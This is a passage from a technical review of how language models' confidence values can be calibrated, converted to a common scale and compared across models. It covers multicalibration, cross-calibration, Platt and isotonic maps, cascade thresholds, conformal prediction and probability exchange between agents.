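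$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

A calibrated model has zero reliability error. Resolution measures discrimination, and it is large when answers with different confidence values have very different success rates.

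With its raw values, B has a reliability error of 0.063, a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.228, which gives the Brier score of 0.29 in the earlier table. C has the same uncertainty, a larger reliability error of 0.103 and a resolution of 0.063, for a score of 0.27. Correcting both models removes the reliability errors and leaves B with a score of 0.228 and C with 0.165. The remaining gap is C's resolution, and correcting B's values cannot close it, because B gives every answer the same value and a correction can only replace that value with another.

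Alves and Vermeersch measured the same quantities on 10,705 answers from Gemma, of which 81% were right. The last column of the table shows how many answers a receiver could accept while keeping 95% of them right. The bottom row shows a hypothetical model that always reports the average accuracy.

| Source of the confidence value | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
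| Classifier on hidden states | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 62.1% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 15.4% |
| Laya, a separate model built to output probabilities | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.2% |
| Number written by Gemma with its answer | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0% |
| Always 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The better calibrated a source was, the fewer answers the receiver could accept from it. Laya is the most informative case because its values covered a wide range, so its low ECE did not come from reporting nearly the same value every time. Its values matched the success rates well, but too many of the answers with the highest values were wrong. After Alves and Vermeersch rescaled all the scores, every method had an ECE of 0.02 or less, but the Brier scores still ranged from 0.09 for the hidden-state classifier to 0.15 for the written numbers.

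Written confidence would probably do better with a stronger model. Its AUROC was only 0.57 for Gemma, far below what Burleigh measured for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a different task. But whatever the model, one threshold can be equally safe for two calibrated senders even though the receiver gets hundreds of usable answers from one and none from the other.

### Calibration within subgroups

Overall calibration can hide errors that cancel. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers questions about US state capitals and academic citations. The model could be underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations, and still be perfectly calibrated on the two together.

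Multicalibration rules this out for a chosen list of groups. It requires that, for every group $g$ on the list and every confidence value $p$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = p,\ \text{task in } g) = p.$$

The groups may overlap, so a question can belong both to "mathematics" and to "high-school level".

Calibration within each group would have protected the receiver in the example with easy and hard tasks. The sender would have reported 0.96 on the easy tasks and 0.64 on the hard ones, so an operator could have sent it only hard tasks without making its values wrong. If separate groups cover all the tasks and the values are calibrated in each, they stay calibrated when the proportions of the groups change, as long as the tasks inside each group stay the same. A sender calibrated on "mathematics" could still become miscalibrated if the mathematics gets harder.

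Detommaso and colleagues form groups either by clustering similar prompts or by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Their basic procedure finds the combination of group and confidence value with the largest error, weighted by how common the combination is, and shifts those values to the observed accuracy. Because groups overlap, one correction can disturb another, so the procedure repeats until no large error is left. Each correction also makes the values more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, apart from small losses due to rounding.

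Calibrating confidence within each group requires a lot of labelled data. Twenty separate groups and ten confidence levels make 200 combinations, so 2,000 checked answers leave an average of ten for each. If the true success rate in a combination is 80%, the rate observed in ten answers will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the corrections can therefore fit chance patterns in the sample. One of their remedies is to correct all answers above or below a given confidence level together, so that each correction uses more answers. Their definition of calibration also allows larger errors in rarer groups, so a receiver with unusual tasks gets the weakest guarantee.

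Confidence values can be well calibrated across a group of answers but poorly calibrated within parts of it. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) estimated the reliability of answers from Qwen3-8B and calibrated the estimates within each topic. Among computer-security answers with values between 0.7 and 0.8, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right, so the values appeared well calibrated. The paper then split these answers by the model's written reasoning. The model was right 50.0% of the time when it had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% of the time when it had not, although the average confidence was about 76% in both cases.

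These figures imply that roughly two in five of the answers belonged to the weaker set. A receiver with a threshold of 0.8 would decline every answer, including those in the stronger set, which were right 90.6% of the time. A receiver with a threshold of 0.7 would accept every answer, including those no better than a coin flip.

Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets, compared with calibrating by topic alone. A receiver often can't form such groups for another model's answers, because it doesn't see that model's reasoning. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) had to change their prompt for GPT-5.4-nano because OpenAI's interface hides what the model writes before its reply. But a receiver that consults two models sees both of their confidence values and can use one model's values to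 group the other's answers.

### Cross-calibration

Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the confidence values that models A and B report on the same task. A is cross-calibrated with respect to B if, for every pair of values $a$ and $b$ that occurs,

$$P(\text{A's answer is correct} \mid c_A = a,\ c_B = b) = a.$$

If A reports 0.9, its answer must be right 90% of the time whether B reported 0.3 or 0.8. This amounts to multicalibration with one group for each value that B reports. It is stricter than calibration, which only requires A to be right 90% of the time on average over B's reports.

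Cross-calibration comes from forecasting theory. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a test, proposed by Feinberg and Stewart in 2008, that checks how often an event happens for each combination of forecasts from several forecasters. With only one forecaster, this is the ordinary calibration test. In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Strähl and Ziegel (2015) describe a cross-calibrated forecaster as one that makes the best use of its competitors' information as well as its own.

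In these works, all the forecasters predict the same event, and Shi and colleagues define cross-calibration for AI agents in the same way. If A and B are each cross-calibrated with respect to the other in this sense, they must report the same number, since both numbers equal the probability of the event given the two reports. Language models often give different answers to a question, so the definition above refers to whether A's own answer is right. Under that definition, two models with different answers can be cross-calibrated with respect to each other and still report different values.

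#### Twenty shared tasks

Suppose A reports 0.9 on 100 tasks and is right on 90. B, now calibrated, reports 0.8 on 100 tasks and is right on 80. The two sets share 20 tasks, of which A gets 10 right and B gets 18 right.

| Tasks | A reports 0.9 | B reports 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A answered (80) | 80 right (100%) | – |
| Only B answered (80) | – | 62 right (77.5%) |
| Both answered (20) | 10 right (50%) | 18 right (90%) |
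| All of the model's tasks (100) | 90 right (90%) | 80 right (80%) |

Both models are calibrated on their own 100 tasks. A receiver that knows this and sees 0.9 from A and 0.8 from B on a shared task will choose A's answer. It gets 10 of the 20 shared tasks right, but would have gotten 18 right by choosing B's answers. At the same stakes as before, it loses 30 points instead of earning 10.

A and B built their records on different tasks, but the same thing can happen when both models answer every task. Suppose A also answers the 80 tasks that only B had answered, reporting 0.6 on each and getting 48 right, and B does the same on the 80 tasks that only A had answered. Each model has now answered all 180 tasks and is calibrated at every value it reports. On the 20 tasks where A reports 0.9 and B reports 0.8, A is still right on 10 and B on 18.

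Choosing the more confident model still works well over the whole set. It gets 152 of the 180 tasks right, compared with 138 for always choosing A and 128 for always choosing B. A receiver that chose B when A reported 0.9 and B reported 0.8, and the more confident model otherwise, would get 160. So comparing calibrated values can help on average but consistently fail for one combination of reports.

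Armstrong found that the right model was usually not the more confident one, but the models were badly calibrated. Correcting each model's calibration separately might have fixed the problem, though the 20 shared tasks show that this isn't guaranteed.

#### Who can supply it

In the first version of the example, A would have to report 0.5 on the shared tasks and 1 on the others to become cross-calibrated. It can't do this reliably without seeing B's report or knowing that B has answered the task, so a sender can't guarantee in advance that its values are cross-calibrated with respect to models it has never encountered. The receiver is better placed because it holds both reports and can keep a record of shared tasks. In an exchange of several messages, each model can instead take the previous message into account. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) calls the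 corresponding condition conversation calibration.

Some routing methods rely on an unstated assumption that a model is calibrated within particular groups of questions. Hao and colleagues group questions into bins by a small model's confidence. In each bin, they subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's to estimate how much more accurate the large model would be. The estimate is right only if the large model's confidence matches its accuracy within each bin, which overall calibration doesn't guarantee. An operator with labelled questions can check the estimate by comparing the two models' accuracies in each bin.

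Checking every combination of reports takes far more data. With five confidence levels, two models produce 25 combinations and five models produce 3,125. Feinberg and Stewart's test requires the observed frequency to be right for every combination, including those that hardly ever occur. When Strähl and Ziegel simulated a cross-calibrated forecaster, it passed the test in only 11% of runs with 10,000 forecasts and 85% of runs with a million.

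Finding a serious failure is much easier. If A's 0.9 were accurate on the 20 shared tasks, A would get about 18 right, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so its 10 correct answers are far too few to be bad luck. B's 18 correct answers are within the normal range for a value of 0.8. A receiver could therefore start by checking the combinations of reports it sees most often and leave the rare ones unchecked, as long as it doesn't treat them as verified.

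### What can be compared

Four kinds of comparison are possible, listed here from the least demanding to the most demanding.

1. Ranks within one model. A receiver can compare two values from the same sender, obtained by the same method on similar tasks, to decide which answer to recheck first. This requires discrimination but not calibration. To set a cascade's threshold, Burleigh tried every value from 0.01 to 0.99 and took the cheapest that kept agreement with the experts within 0.02 of the large model's. Ranks may also carry over to new tasks better than thresholds do. On the six unfamiliar question sets, the AUROC of Alves and Vermeersch's classifier fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

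2. Values on one task distribution. If several senders are calibrated for the same event on the receiver's tasks, equal values stand for equal average success rates, and one threshold serves them all. The receiver needs checked answers from each sender on tasks like its own.

3. Values within subgroups. If the senders are also calibrated within each group of tasks, their values remain comparable when the mix of groups changes. The receiver or the sender has to choose the groups beforehand and have enough checked answers in each.

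4. Values given the other model's report. If each model is cross-calibrated with respect to the other, a receiver can choose between their answers to the same task by taking the higher value. This requires a record of tasks that both models answered. It doesn't guarantee calibration within topics or other subgroups, so a receiver that needs both has to sort by topic and by the other model's report at the same time.

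## Converting confidence values to a common scale

If a model's answers at 0.9 are right only 65% of the time, a receiver can treat its 0.9 as 0.65. A calibration map is a function that makes such a replacement for every value a model reports. Calibration maps put different models' values on one scale, the frequency of correct answers, without changing the models. Only a developer can train a model to report calibrated values, as Fan and colleagues did, but anyone with a record of the model's checked answers can fit a map.

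### Fitting a calibration map

A developer first collects answers from the model and checks which are correct. The developer then fits a function that predicts correctness from the raw confidence values, and tests it on answers that were not used to fit it.

The simplest function sorts the values into bins and replaces each value with the share of correct answers in its bin. Isotonic regression sets the bins from the data. It requires only that the estimated accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and it merges neighbouring values that break this rule. If 100 answers at 0.8 are correct 70% of the time and 100 answers at 0.9 are correct 66% of the time, both values become 0.68.

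Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. It converts a confidence value $c$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, multiplies by one number, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability:

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The fitting procedure finds the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = -0.7$, for example, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.65 and 0.6 becomes 0.39. Alves and Vermeersch use log-odds because the values from an already calibrated sender then stay the same, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

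Temperature scaling divides a model's internal scores by a single parameter, $T$, before they become probabilities. For a single confidence value, this amounts to Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$, so 0.5 always stays at 0.5 and no value can cross it. If a model is right 30% of the time when it reports 0.9, temperature scaling can lower the 0.9 to just above 0.5 but not to 0.3.

This probably explains some of the results in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which compares the four methods on the verbalised confidence of small open models. It fits each map on half of the answers and measures the ECE on the other half. PopQA and NQOpen are sets of factual questions.

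| Model and question set | Raw ECE | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Temperature scaling was the best method on MMLU, where the raw error was small, and the worst on the other three. Bins made the error on MMLU larger than it had been with no correction. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective. In that study, however, bins and isotonic regression did about as well as Platt scaling, which the researchers link to their larger training sets. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026)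 also notes that isotonic regression can correct errors that do not follow Platt's curve, but that its results vary more from sample to sample. With a few hundred labelled answers, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice.

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) points out that none of these methods changes the model's answers. They also can't make confidence values better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Hao and colleagues note that their maps keep the order of the confidence values, so the maps work only if higher confidence already tends to go with higher accuracy. If a model's more confident answers were right less often, isotonic regression would map every confidence value to the model's average accuracy.

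A developer with few labelled answers can still test a map on answers not used to fit it. Alves and Vermeersch divided their answers into ten parts, fitted Platt scaling on nine and applied it to the tenth. They repeated this until every answer had a value from a map fitted without it.

### One map for each model

A system could also convert one model's values directly into another's, for instance by working out which value from B means the same as 0.9 from A. This would take a separate conversion for each ordered pair of models, or $n(n-1)$ conversions for $n$ models, so ten models would need 90. Converting each model's values to frequencies of correct answers takes one map per model, so ten models need 10. Adding an eleventh model would require 20 more direct conversions, but only one more map.

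Using one model as the reference would also keep the number small, since each of the other nine would need only a conversion to that model's scale. But all nine conversions would go out of date whenever the reference model changed, and a receiver would still need to work out how values on that scale relate to the chance of being right. A frequency does not depend on any model in this way, and a receiver can compare it directly with a threshold calculated from its own gains and losses.

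The maps calibrate each model separately, so choosing the higher of two values on the same task isn't safe without cross-calibration. A map can also take the previous message in an exchange as a second input, which makes conversation calibration possible.

### How many labelled answers a map needs

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model is right when it reports one particular value. If the true rate is $p$, the number of checked answers that fixes it to within a margin $e$ at 95% confidence is about

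$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

for a rate near 0.8 and a margin of 0.05. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers, about 984. These figures are for a single confidence level on one task distribution. Five levels would need about 1,230 answers, and ten models with five levels each would need about 12,300.

Platt scaling needs fewer labelled examples because it estimates only two numbers and uses every answer to estimate both. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of token-probability scores on mathematics questions with different numbers of labelled examples, and found that 50 were enough to reduce it substantially. Checking the result takes more examples, because with 50 answers an accuracy near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. A developer could therefore improve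 a sender's values with 50 examples and still not know whether a corrected 0.8 meant 0.7 or 0.9.

The effort needed to label data depends on the task. A program can run tests on thousands of pieces of code overnight. Labeling the marking decisions at Khan Academy took 6,300 expert ratings. Burleigh reports a median of 4.1 seconds per rating, but an expert would take far longer to judge a medical or legal answer.

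### Where to apply the map

A map can sit with the sender, with the receiver, or in a gateway, meaning a program that relays messages between models.

The sender's developer knows which version, prompt and reasoning setting produced each value, and can use internal scores that outsiders never see. A map the developer builds serves every receiver. However, the developer usually doesn't know what tasks the receivers will send, and may never learn whether the answers were right.

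A receiver has information about its own tasks and often about how the answers turned out, but it needs a separate map for each sender. Ten receivers that each use ten senders need 100 maps, and each receiver has to collect its own labels for each sender. A receiver also depends on the sender's provider to announce changes.

A gateway needs only ten maps for the same traffic, and it can pool results from all the receivers to collect labels faster than any of them could alone. The gateway works only if the receivers report their results back. Each pooled map also fits the average mix of tasks, so a receiver with mostly hard tasks would get values that are too high unless the gateway kept separate maps for different kinds of task.

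Only one party should apply the map. If a sender starts correcting its 0.9 to 0.65 and the receiver keeps applying its old map, with $a = 0.6$ and $b = -0.7$, the receiver will lower the value again, to 0.42.

#### A new model version

Suppose a model's old version was right on 65% of the answers it gave with a confidence of 0.9, and the new version is right on 88%. A map fitted on the old version still converts 0.9 to 0.65, so a receiver with a threshold of 0.8 declines answers it should accept. If the new version is less accurate at 0.9 than the old one, a receiver can accept answers it should decline. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that newer models are not always better calibrated, so an outdated map could cause either error. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports that a map fitted on one model may work on a second, even though a map fitted on the second fails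 on the first.

Refitting can take little work if the labels come from an answer key or a set of tests, because the developer can run the new version on the old questions and grade its answers automatically. If people judged each of the old answers individually, they also have to judge the new version's answers.

#### A new workload

When the tasks change, the old questions no longer help. The exception is the favourable case behind the formula in the previous section, in which the sender's overall accuracy changes but the spreads of confidence values for right and wrong answers do not. Every calibrated value then shifts by the same amount in log-odds, so the developer can keep $a$ and replace $b$ with

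$$b' = b + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

In the earlier example, where accuracy falls from 81% to 65%, $b$ drops by 0.83. The developer needs to estimate only one new quantity, the accuracy on the new tasks. If the spreads also change, the developer has to refit the whole map.

### Speaker recognition

Researchers who build speaker-recognition systems faced a similar problem and settled on a common scale. These systems compare two recordings and produce a score for how alike the voices are. Each system has its own scale, so a score of 12 from one system says nothing about what 12 means from another. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, describe how researchers convert the raw score $s$ into a log-likelihood ratio:

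$$\mathrm{LLR}(s) = \ln\frac{P(s \mid \text{same speaker})}{P(s \mid \text{different speakers})}.$$

The usual map takes a score $s$ to $as + b$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted by logistic regression on pairs of recordings whose speakers are known. This is essentially Platt scaling.

The ratio measures only how strongly the recordings favour one explanation over the other. To get a probability, the user adds the LLR to the log-odds, before the comparison, that the speakers are the same person, then converts the sum to a probability. Suppose the LLR is 5, so the score is about 148 times more likely if the voices belong to the same person than if they don't. A bank whose callers are genuine 99 times in 100 can be almost certain of the caller's identity. With the same LLR from the same system, an investigator comparing a recording with 1,000 equally likely suspects would give this match a probability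 of only about 13%.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly evaluated such systems. Up to 2010, it assessed calibration for a single set of error costs. In 2012 it began requiring teams to submit likelihood ratios instead of yes-or-no decisions. *The VOiCES from a Distance Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2019), the rules for a later competition, also required likelihood ratios, expressed as logarithms to a specified base, and scored systems on the accuracy of the ratios.

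Maps fitted on one evaluation worked well on the next. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer fitted theirs on 427,375 comparisons from NIST's 2008 data and applied them to about 10 million from 2010, in 25 combinations of recording length. They measured the results with a loss sensitive to calibration at every threshold. Logistic regression gave an average loss of 0.376, and the lowest any order-preserving correction could have reached was 0.370.

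Language models could send the same kind of value, based on the ratio of how often a sender reports a given confidence when it is right to how often it does so when it is wrong. The receiver would add the logarithm of this ratio to the log-odds of the sender's accuracy on the receiver's own tasks. The sender would then not need to supply a new map when a change in workload alters its accuracy but not these ratios.

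However, speaker recognition is an easier case than language models. Every system has the same task, judging whether two voices belong to the same person, and labels are plentiful because researchers know who made each recording. Even so, the likelihood ratio depends on more than the score. *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) defines it relative to background information, including modelling assumptions and data. *Multi-source Domain Adaptation for Text-independent Forensic Speaker Recognition* (2022) reports its calibration results separately for four recording conditions, including clean and distant speech. For a language model, the conditions include every subject and type of task that users bring to it.

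### MARGIN's running correction

MARGIN, Armstrong's system for adding up the confidence behind each candidate answer, updates its corrections as results come in instead of using a fixed map. It needs no labelled set in advance. The coordinating program receives only answers, stated confidence values and later outcomes.

MARGIN divides the confidence scale into three equal bands. For each model $i$ and band $k$, it keeps a running accuracy $\hat a_{i,k}$ and a running average of stated confidence $\bar c_{i,k}$. It works as follows:

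1. Both averages start at the midpoint of the band, so their ratio is 1 and the first confidence values pass through unchanged.
2. When the program learns whether an answer with confidence $c$ was right ($o = 1$) or wrong ($o = 0$), it moves both averages 4% of the way towards the new observation:
$$\hat a_{i,k} \leftarrow 0.96\,\hat a_{i,k} + 0.04\,o, \qquad \bar c_{i,k} \leftarrow 0.96\,\bar c_{i,k} + 0.04\,c.$$
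3. The correction factor for the band is $\gamma_{i,k} = \hat a_{i,k}/\bar c_{i,k}$.
4. A band with few observations borrows from the same model's other bands. After $n$ observations, the band's own factor has weight $n/(n+100)$, and a factor computed over all the model's bands has the rest.
5. The program multiplies each new confidence value by the blended factor, caps the result at 1, and adds it to the total for that answer.

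Suppose a new model reports 0.9 and is wrong. Its running accuracy falls from 0.833, the midpoint of the top band, to 0.800, and its average confidence rises to 0.836. The factor is now 0.800/0.836, or 0.957, so the next 0.9 counts as 0.86. If the model keeps reporting 0.9 and is right 60% of the time, the factor settles near 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, and its 0.9 counts as about 0.60.

Suppose the same model has 300 observations in the top band but only 25 in the middle band, where it reports 0.5 and is right half the time. The middle band's own factor is 1, and the factor over all bands is 0.68. Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 respectively gives a blended factor of 0.75, so 0.5 counts as 0.37. This value will stay too low until the middle band has more observations.

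At the 4% rate, the program discounts old tasks quickly, but its estimates are noisy. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the running accuracy would typically be off by about 7 percentage points by chance. A 0.5% rate would reduce this noise. But when Armstrong tested that rate by switching from easy to hard programming tasks, the ECE on the hard tasks was 0.471, compared with 0.131 at the 4% rate.

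Armstrong proves that updating a model's running accuracy faster after wrong answers, to penalise overconfidence, gives a biased estimate even when the model's true accuracy is constant. With an update rate of 2% after right answers and 8% after wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time would end up with an average running accuracy of 50%.

#### Choosing between 18 models

Armstrong tested MARGIN on archived answers from 18 models, nine served from the cloud and nine run locally. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, and from the hard subset of BigCodeBench. For each task, the model wrote a program and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, and automatic tests checked whether the program was right. MARGIN started each benchmark with no history, and the results are averages over 100 random task orders.

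| Benchmark | Tasks | Right answer chosen, raw confidence | Right answer chosen, MARGIN | Difference in points (95% interval) | Right model more confident, raw | Right model more confident, MARGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 94.5% | 95.3% | +0.8 (−1.1 to +3.0) | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| MBPP | 257 | 87.9% | 92.3% | +4.3 (+1.9 to +7.0) | 49.9% | 81.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 144 | 13.9% | 27.9% | +14.0 (+7.9 to +20.0) | 42.4% | 63.4% |

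The last two columns apply the earlier test to pairs of models where exactly one was right. On BigCodeBench, correction moved the result from below chance to clearly above it. Models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate there (correlation −0.69). Among the nine cloud models alone, the raw figure was 45.7%, with an interval that included 50%, so the below-chance result may depend on the local models in the pool.

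MARGIN chose more right answers on two of the three benchmarks, and the result on HumanEval was inconclusive. The size of the gains depends on how the program breaks ties. Raw confidence left the top answer tied on 60% to 79% of tasks, and the program broke these ties using a fixed order of model names. If it had broken them at random, the expected gains would have been 8.8 points on HumanEval, 10.6 on MBPP and 12.8 on BigCodeBench, all clearly above zero. The fixed order apparently happened to favour good models on the two easier benchmarks.

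Much of the improvement probably comes from learning which models to trust. Within a band, MARGIN multiplies all of a model's values by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. In the tests with changing tasks, using one band instead of three barely changed the ECE in most cases. The selection results compare MARGIN only with raw confidence, so they do not show that consulting 18 models beats using the best one.

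#### Changes in the workload

In a second set of experiments, MARGIN carried its corrections over as nine cloud models moved from one set of tasks to another. Armstrong compared it with five other running methods given the same feedback. After a move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, the ECE was 0.668 with raw values, 0.153 with a running version of Platt scaling and 0.130 with MARGIN. MARGIN beat all five on this move and on the one from MBPP to BigCodeBench. On a move between two sets of exam questions, it beat four, and the comparison with Platt scaling was inconclusive. All the methods ran with fixed settings, so better tuning might change the ranking.

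MARGIN did less well without a history. When every method started from nothing on BigCodeBench, four of the five had a lower ECE.

The correction also depends heavily on feedback. In the main experiments, the program received feedback on whether each model's answer was right, which is practical for code but not for most work. When Armstrong limited feedback to the model with the highest corrected confidence, the ECE after the move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench rose from 0.130 to 0.465. Models that the program rarely picks keep their outdated corrections, whether too high or too low. Checking some answers from the other models might help, but Armstrong did not test this.

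### A separate threshold for each model

A cascade can work without a common scale. The operator only needs to find a threshold for each small model, and pass a question to the larger model when the small model's raw confidence value falls below it. Burleigh's procedure chose thresholds of 0.77 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.80 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.99 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With these thresholds, the small models sent 7%, 47% and 13% of their cases to the larger model, respectively. The thresholds hardly changed when Burleigh chose them on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest.

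Burleigh partly attributes the 47% to GPT-5.4 nano's underconfidence, but correcting its confidence values would not have reduced the figure. An order-preserving map would have raised the values and the best threshold together, so the same cases would have gone to the larger model. To send fewer cases there at the same accuracy, the operator would need a small model that is more accurate or better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

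Separate thresholds work only if the values discriminate to some extent between correct and incorrect outputs, the labelled cases resemble the cases to come, and the operator's targets stay the same. Burleigh expects that operators of poorly calibrated models will need new labelled data for each deployment.

The larger model must also be able to fix the errors it receives. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* tested this with three pairs of small open models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. It used the margin between the two most likely options as the confidence score and measured how well a low score picked out errors that the larger model corrected. The average AUROC was 0.705 for classifying topics and 0.612 for reading comprehension, but only 0.510 for a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. On that test, the small models were often confident and wrong, and passing on the least confident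 half of the questions was hardly better than passing on a random half.

When questions in all four languages were ranked together, the share sent to the larger model also differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Ranking the questions within each language removed these gaps with little loss of overall accuracy. The operator therefore needs a separate cut-off for each language as well as each model.

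A threshold is in effect a single point on a calibration map. It marks the confidence value at which one model's answers cross one level of acceptable risk. A program that weighs answers from two models against each other needs the full map, because it must interpret confidence values other than the threshold.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the confidence value with a set of answers. The method comes with a guarantee that these sets will contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. The guarantee can hold even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated.

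To set this up for multiple-choice questions, a developer takes $n$ questions with known answers and scores each one as $s = 1 - P(\text{right option})$, using the probability the model gave. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off $\hat q$. On a new question, the sender includes every option whose probability is at least $1 - \hat q$.

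With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A model that gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 would send the first two. The guarantee holds because the new question's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. An overconfident model gets a looser cut-off and sends larger sets.

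This reasoning assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new question with any of the 99 would not change the probabilities. A change in the workload or the model breaks the assumption.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions. Suppose a sender returns a single answer for 50 questions and gets 40 right, and for another 50 it returns sets of several options that always include the right answer. Its coverage is 90%, but its single answers are right only 80% of the time. A receiver that needs 90% accuracy before acting on a single answer can't rely on the guarantee. Even if two senders have the same coverage, their sets don't show which sender is more likely to be right on a given question.

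#### Filtering messages between robots

*CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction to decide which messages robots should send each other. Two simulated robots explore a house, each with three questions to answer, such as where someone left a cushion. When one robot sees an object, its language model judges whether the object is what the other robot is looking for, or is likely to be near it. The robot reports the object only if the probability of that judgment is above a threshold, which the researchers set using examples from 20 other scenes.

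On 420 questions in 70 scenes, the robots answered 68% correctly after 0.4 units of normalised time. Robots that explored by a fixed rule and did not communicate took 0.8 units to reach 65%. Without the conformal step, communication helped little, and the results resembled those of robots that used a similar search method and sent no messages. Sending the same number of randomly chosen objects did not help either, so the gain came from the choice of objects.

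The results support filtering more than they support the coverage guarantee. The standard method keeps nearly all the true options, but Zhang and colleagues' rule, as they describe it, keeps only options that score above a high quantile of the calibration scores, which can drop many relevant objects. They also treat all object pairs as independent, although pairs from the same house are likely to have a lot in common. The method needed token probabilities, so they used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead of a stronger closed one.

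#### Setting thresholds in a cascade

*RouteNLP* uses conformal methods to set the thresholds in its routing system. At 500 labelled examples per threshold, setting one for each of six tasks at each of the three tiers that can pass a question upwards takes up to 9,000 examples.

The system sets each threshold at about the 95th percentile of uncertainty among adequate answers, so about 95% of them pass. *RouteNLP* claims that this limits the share of cases in which the system accepts an inadequate answer to 5%, but the procedure as described does not guarantee that. If inadequate answers had the same distribution of uncertainty as adequate ones, about 95% of them would pass too. The measured rate of 4.2% is therefore better evidence than the claimed 5% limit.

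The rate rose to 8.1% when the researchers switched the system to a different subject area. They recommend treating conformal thresholds as a starting point and monitoring results in use. They also recalculate the thresholds whenever they retrain a model.

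## Exchanging probabilities over several rounds

Two models that hold different evidence can send probabilities back and forth, each revising its own after reading the other's. Suppose two coding agents have read different files of the same program and need to decide whether a change is safe. The first reports a 70% chance that it is. The second combines this with what it found in its own files and replies with 55%, and the first may then revise its estimate. Both estimates are for the same event, so the agents can stop once the two are close. Calibration affects whether the estimates become close and how accurate the final one is.

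### Aumann's agreement theorem

The theory starts from a 1976 result by Robert Aumann about two people who reason by Bayes' rule and begin with the same probabilities for everything, called a common prior. Each then sees different evidence and works out a new probability for some event, called a posterior. Aumann proved that if the two posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

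Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two such people can reach agreement by telling each other their posteriors in turn, as long as the number of possible states of the world is finite. They never have to reveal their evidence. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages are enough for the two to come within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$, however complicated the evidence is.

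Language models do not meet these assumptions. Two models from different companies have no common prior that either could write down, and computing an exact posterior is infeasible for most real questions.

### Conversation calibration

Collina and colleagues prove a similar result from a much weaker assumption. They have in mind a doctor and a diagnostic model, but the mathematics treats the two parties alike, so both could be models. For each question in a long series, the parties take turns sending a probability until two consecutive messages differ by less than $\varepsilon$. They then learn the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

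Let $p_k$ be the message in round $k$. The party that speaks in that round is conversation calibrated if, over all the questions on which the exchange gets that far,

$$E[\,y \mid p_k = v,\ p_{k-1} = v'\,] = v$$

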